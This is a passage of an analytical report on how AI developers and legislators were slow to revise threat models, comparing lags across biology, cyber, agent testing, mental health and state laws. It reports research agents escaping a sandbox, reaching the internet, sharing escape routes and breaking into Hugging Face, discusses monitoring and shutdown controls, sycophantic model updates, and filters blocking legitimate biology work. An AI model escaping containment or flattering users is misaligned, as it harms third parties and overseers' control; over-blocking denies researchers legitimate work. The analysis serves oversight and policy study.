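|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Novices are the people to measure | January 2024: experts gained more than students in OpenAI's trial | None at OpenAI that gives experts more weight, by December 2026 | 24 + 11 = 35, open | Partly met: the evidence was weak, but no stated reason covers trained users |
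| Cyber | Serious danger starts with high-value exploits against hardened targets | May 2024: Google DeepMind's threshold for automated attacks on weakly defended organisations | April 2025 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Not met: the revision came before the first model that needed it |
| Agents in testing | Safeguards matter most at release | July 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face | August 2026 for monitoring of tests; none to the framework by December | 8 − 7 = 1; for the framework, 12 − 7 = 5, open | Partly met: OpenAI had a reason for monitoring other work first, but it weakened in May |
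| Users' mental health | Harm needs a malicious user | August 2024: testers seem to bond with GPT-4o | May 2025: release tests for sycophancy | 12 − 3 = 9 | Met, though commercial pressure could produce the same record |
| State laws | 10^26 training operations mark out the models to regulate | April 2025: reasoning methods add ability with less training | None by July 2026, when Illinois adopted the same figure | 12 + 3 = 15, open | Partly met: legislators explained a high threshold, but not this number |
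| Teams | Specialists in a fixed list of fields will cover the main dangers | July 2026: agents show long-range autonomy, which has no Tracked Category | None published by December 2026 | 12 − 7 = 5, open | Impossible to judge without staffing figures |

The evidence in the table row on state laws comes from OpenAI, which those laws cover. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities with less training than before, and concluded that it needed tests it could run more often. California, New York and Illinois all settled on their final definitions after that, and all three definitions count only training.

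### How the starting date changes the lags

The measured lag is much longer when counted from the earliest warning than from a clear harm or from a model that crosses the threshold.

| Case | Earliest warning | Months from the warning | First clear harm or capable model | Months from that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | March 2022: specialists design toxic molecules | 57, open | None established | No lag |
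| Cyber | December 2023: Mowshowitz calls the Critical thresholds too high | 16 | February 2026: the first model treated as High | −10 |
| Agents in testing | May 2023: Shevlane and colleagues warn about badly managed tests | 39 | July 2026 | 1 |
| Users' mental health | March 2023: OpenAI warns of overreliance | 26 | April 2025: the sycophantic update | 1 |
| State laws | October 2023: Biden's order treats its figure as provisional | 33, open | None established | No lag |
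| Teams | December 2023: OpenAI calls its list of risks incomplete | 36, open | July 2026 | 5, open |

Counting the lag from the earliest warning is too harsh, because nobody could have acted on all the many warnings in the documents of 2023. But a threat model is meant to let people act before anyone gets hurt, so counting from the first harm is too lenient. Counting from a published argument falls somewhere between the two. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, first posted in May 2024, describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months and gradually changes, although each reply would pass a standard safety test. If the count for mental health starts with that paper, the lag is 12 months instead of 9.

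For the agents, counting from public dates makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. Its staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May 2026, about three months before the company required monitoring of such tests. Counting from when staff noticed is the fairer measure of the company's conduct, since outsiders could not have known about the access.

Some revisions were quick or even early. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests within weeks of withdrawing the update, and after only three months the UK AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities double. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered internal use more than a year before the break-in. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework's treatment of misaligned models inside the company much better than the old version's single sentence, but still inadequate.

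Other thresholds needed no revision. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections under a threshold it had already published, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra under the existing definition of Critical.

### Six explanations for the delays

Anchoring has at least five rivals, and several of them predict the same slow record. Each one also predicts something the others do not.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart | Does the observation exist? |
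|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | New staff who see the evidence but not the old categories draw up a different list from long-serving staff | No published comparison |
| A reasoned priority for severe harms | A record from before the decision compares the expected harm from the tracked and the omitted risks | Only in part: OpenAI published criteria but no comparison |
| Preference for what people can measure | A risk gains or loses its place when a test appears or fails, while estimates of its severity stay the same | In part for autonomy, but persuasion is a counterexample |
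| Competitive pressure | A company loosens a rule after a rival's release, or rejects a safeguard because of its cost | OpenAI overrode testers' doubts about a popular update; no such record for the agents |
| Scarce specialists | A company postpones a test for lack of staff and runs it once it has hired them | No public case |
| Cost of changing a commitment | Practice changes quickly while the official text stays the same | Yes, at OpenAI since July 2026, but careful drafting also takes time |

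Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, argues that the untrained attacker dominates discussion of AI bioweapon risk because testers can easily build and score an evaluation for that case. She contrasts this with Denmark's national assessment of biological threats, published in the summer of 2026, which by her account found that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background and significant help to competent ones. Her explanation is plausible, because a person who starts with little skill has more room for visible improvement. The severity of a pandemic doesn't explain the focus on novices, and neither does a shortage of specialists, since OpenAI found enough experts for its first trial. Anchoring on OpenAI's own 2023 text fits less well than Sørensen's explanation, because that text included experts in the High threshold and someone anchored to it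 should have kept them there.

The time OpenAI took to revise its cyber levels needs little explanation. It had called the 2023 levels "speculative" and changed them before they mattered, and eleven months is not a long time to adopt an idea from a competitor's framework.

In the case of the agents, the difficulty of measuring long-range autonomy helps explain why OpenAI moved it to its Research Categories. It does not explain why the company left cyber tests unmonitored, since its monitors already worked on other tasks. If OpenAI did so because it thought other work was riskier, as it said, then it set its priorities deliberately but misjudged the risk. Competitive pressure may also have contributed, because monitoring uses computing power that researchers want. An internal proposal to monitor the tests, with a reply that this would take too much computing power, would be decisive evidence,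 but nobody has published one.

OpenAI did plan for competition in one respect. Its 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. An announcement under this clause would give outsiders direct evidence that a rival had affected a safety rule, but the clause has no bearing on a test that nobody thought to monitor.

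Commercial pressure fits the mental health case best, because users liked the sycophantic update. Difficulty of measurement explains less, since OpenAI built tests for sycophancy soon afterwards and dropped persuasion even though it had been able to measure it. Severity explains why neither problem stayed in the catastrophe framework. OpenAI wrote that it set a high bar so the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handled lesser harms elsewhere. But severity doesn't explain the gap in the release tests outside the framework.

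The slow pace of legislatures probably explains why the state laws have kept their numbers. But the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and had not done so by July 2026 either, so legal difficulty cannot be the whole reason such numbers persist. Officials may think the numbers are still right, or may keep them because developers can easily count operations.

Limited resources could explain some of the teams' delay. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete to simulate how late evaluators would notice a new ability. Evaluators who carried on as usual with a limited budget were prone to substantial lags, even without being anchored to an old idea. But the simulation shows only that a tight budget can cause delay, and the amounts teams actually budget for each risk are secret.

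Changing a commitment may have become harder since 2025. When OpenAI revised its framework that April, neither California's law nor the European code of practice was in place. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, based partly on the framework, to explain how its practices meet both, so a rewrite now probably involves more lawyers. On the other hand, OpenAI has always called the framework a living document, and AI Lab Watch complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. A promise that vague is easy to revise. Since OpenAI publicly announced a rewrite in August 2026, leaving the text alone has also been bad for its reputation.

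### What the delay cost

The harm so far is easier to describe than to measure. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and families allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths. There is no common unit for a compromised server and a death in which ChatGPT's role is disputed. Adding up all the harm would also overstate the effect of slow revision, because some of the harm had other causes, such as a badly configured test.

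The delay also meant that nobody built certain tests. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes a system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. It argues that conventional evaluations capture the immediate output and miss the effects of long use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers freeze a trained model before they evaluate and release it, so their results would no longer describe a model that kept learning from its users. In biology, the missing test is a trial that gives experts and novices the same unrestricted model. Nobody can say what these tests would have found, and some might have found nothing.

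The clearest loss is that existing safeguards did not cover the tests. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring system, the early alert came only about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A rough calculation suggests that even OpenAI lost more from the delay than it saved. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers. The break-in began on 10 July, 45 days after an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. Monitoring the affected work throughout that period would have used as much computing as 9 days of the work itself (45 × 0.2). OpenAI's later pause in reinforcement learning lasted 14 days. The comparison is loose, because the pause covered different work and freed computers for other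 uses, but the pause was only part of what OpenAI lost.

OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them one at a time. A significant number were still waiting for clearance in mid-August, and the company reported great cost and delays to its research. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

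### Blocked biology and safeguards that were ready

Giving too much weight to an early threat model also does harm, and it may be harming biologists now. Sørensen writes that Anthropic's recent limits on biological work have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. Her example is SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used to carry genes), which she says can no longer use one of the most advanced models. This is one blogger's account, with no count of the people affected or estimate of the research lost, so it shows that the harm exists but not that it is large.

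Even an accurate filter can block a lot of legitimate work if attackers are rare. Suppose users ask a million biology questions and ten come from attackers. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers' questions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest will block nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may be worth it if one of the nine would have led to a pandemic. Developers could make this trade-off easier to judge by publishing how often biologists successfully appeal against a block.

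The early work on biology also had benefits. Anthropic had strong safeguards ready in May 2025, and nine months later OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. The defences also apply to other risks. OpenAI's safeguards for any Tracked Category are models that refuse harmful requests, monitoring of use, and access only for trusted people. It relied on restricted access when it released Astra.

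In its 2024 biology trial, OpenAI tested GPT-4 without its usual refusals, which was fairly safe because the model could only write text. Reusing this method was no longer safe in 2026, when the models were agents that could attack other computers.

Whether faster revision would have prevented the harm is uncertain, because the replay shows when an alert would have sounded but not how people would have responded. In June, staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue. When another model reached the internet in September, the new system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This response was far better, but it came after the model had escaped. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

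Earlier attention to agents would have required people and money, and some of both might have come from work on biological threats. That might have delayed Anthropic's filters. Nobody may ever know whether those filters have stopped an attack, because an attacker who gives up leaves little evidence.

### AI safety debt

In software engineering, technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Wallich and Douglas extend the idea to AI in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's safety approach and the one it needs. A company can therefore take on this debt without relaxing any rules, because a more capable model may need protection that the last one did not.

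Wallich and Douglas argue that four properties make safety debt harder to manage than technical debt, and the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates all of them:

- Capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably. OpenAI underestimated what its research model could do.
- Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its task.
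- The harm falls largely on third parties. Hugging Face had no part in the test.
- Adversaries, or the AI systems themselves, may exploit the gaps. The agents actively searched for ways out.

Their remedy is a register of "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and the decisions that depend on it, and the company assesses in advance how that evidence will degrade. The claim on a card for OpenAI's cyber tests might have been that agents in the test environment could not reach the internet. The evidence would have been the design of the environment and any attempts people had made to break out of it. The decision that depended on this claim was to run the tests without monitors.

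The evidence on such a card becomes outdated as models improve. Suppose OpenAI had last checked the claim in April 2025, 15 months before the break-in. If cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, they would have grown by a factor of 2^(15/8), or 3.7, by July 2026. With the institute's later estimate of 4.7 months, the factor is 2^(15/4.7), or 9.1. A sandbox's success against the earlier models would have been weak evidence that it could contain the later ones. The card should therefore expire whenever a clearly stronger model enters the environment, rather than on a fixed date. It should also expire as soon as anyone finds forbidden internet access, which would have been in late May.

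A register would not have been enough by itself. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know about the message board, so someone below them would have needed a duty to update the card and the authority to stop the test. Companies would also write their own cards, so they could leave out the most embarrassing gaps. Clearing part of this debt required no new science, because OpenAI already had the monitors.

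### The objection from safety engineering

A more basic criticism is that developers were revising the wrong kind of tool. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that tests of what a model can do have displaced the methods engineers developed for nuclear power, aviation and defence. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI.

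In those older fields, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular system in a particular setting. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Engineers then have to show that the system stays below the limit. They can express the requirement as a safety integrity level. At the strictest level, a protective function may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed.

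AI developers instead test a general-purpose model, choose their own thresholds and decide what counts as safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this gives companies a decision that belongs to the public. They also think developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" without the rigour behind them. A safety case is properly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military AI, where they fear that officials will mistake a capability test for proof that a system is dependable.

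Much of this criticism applies to the frameworks and laws compared here. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk without naming an acceptable probability. California's law specifies a number of deaths, but not how likely they are allowed to be. A company could revise its list of dangers every month without ever saying how much risk is acceptable.

The best reply is that the older methods need a defined use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The methods also work best when engineers know how often things fail, and there is no known failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. OpenAI makes this point when it says new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. In 2025, capability tests gave Anthropic a reason to act on biological risks that a record of past accidents would not have provided. The two approaches can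 also work together. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, though they deny the result is a safety assessment.

This reply is much weaker for the test environment, because a sandbox is an ordinary engineered system with one purpose. OpenAI could have set a failure rate for it. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 10,000 runs. If each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks runs once and failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999^898, or about 9 per cent. If it fails once in 100 runs, an escape is practically certain. Even this simple estimate would have led OpenAI to ask what happens after an escape, and so to consider monitoring.

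The estimate also shows where the older methods need to change. Failures were not independent in July 2026, because the agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's way out could help the others. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its development process. Khlaaf and Myers West would require those cases to show that the risk is below a limit set by someone other than OpenAI, and a security engineer would require them to assume that the agents are working together.
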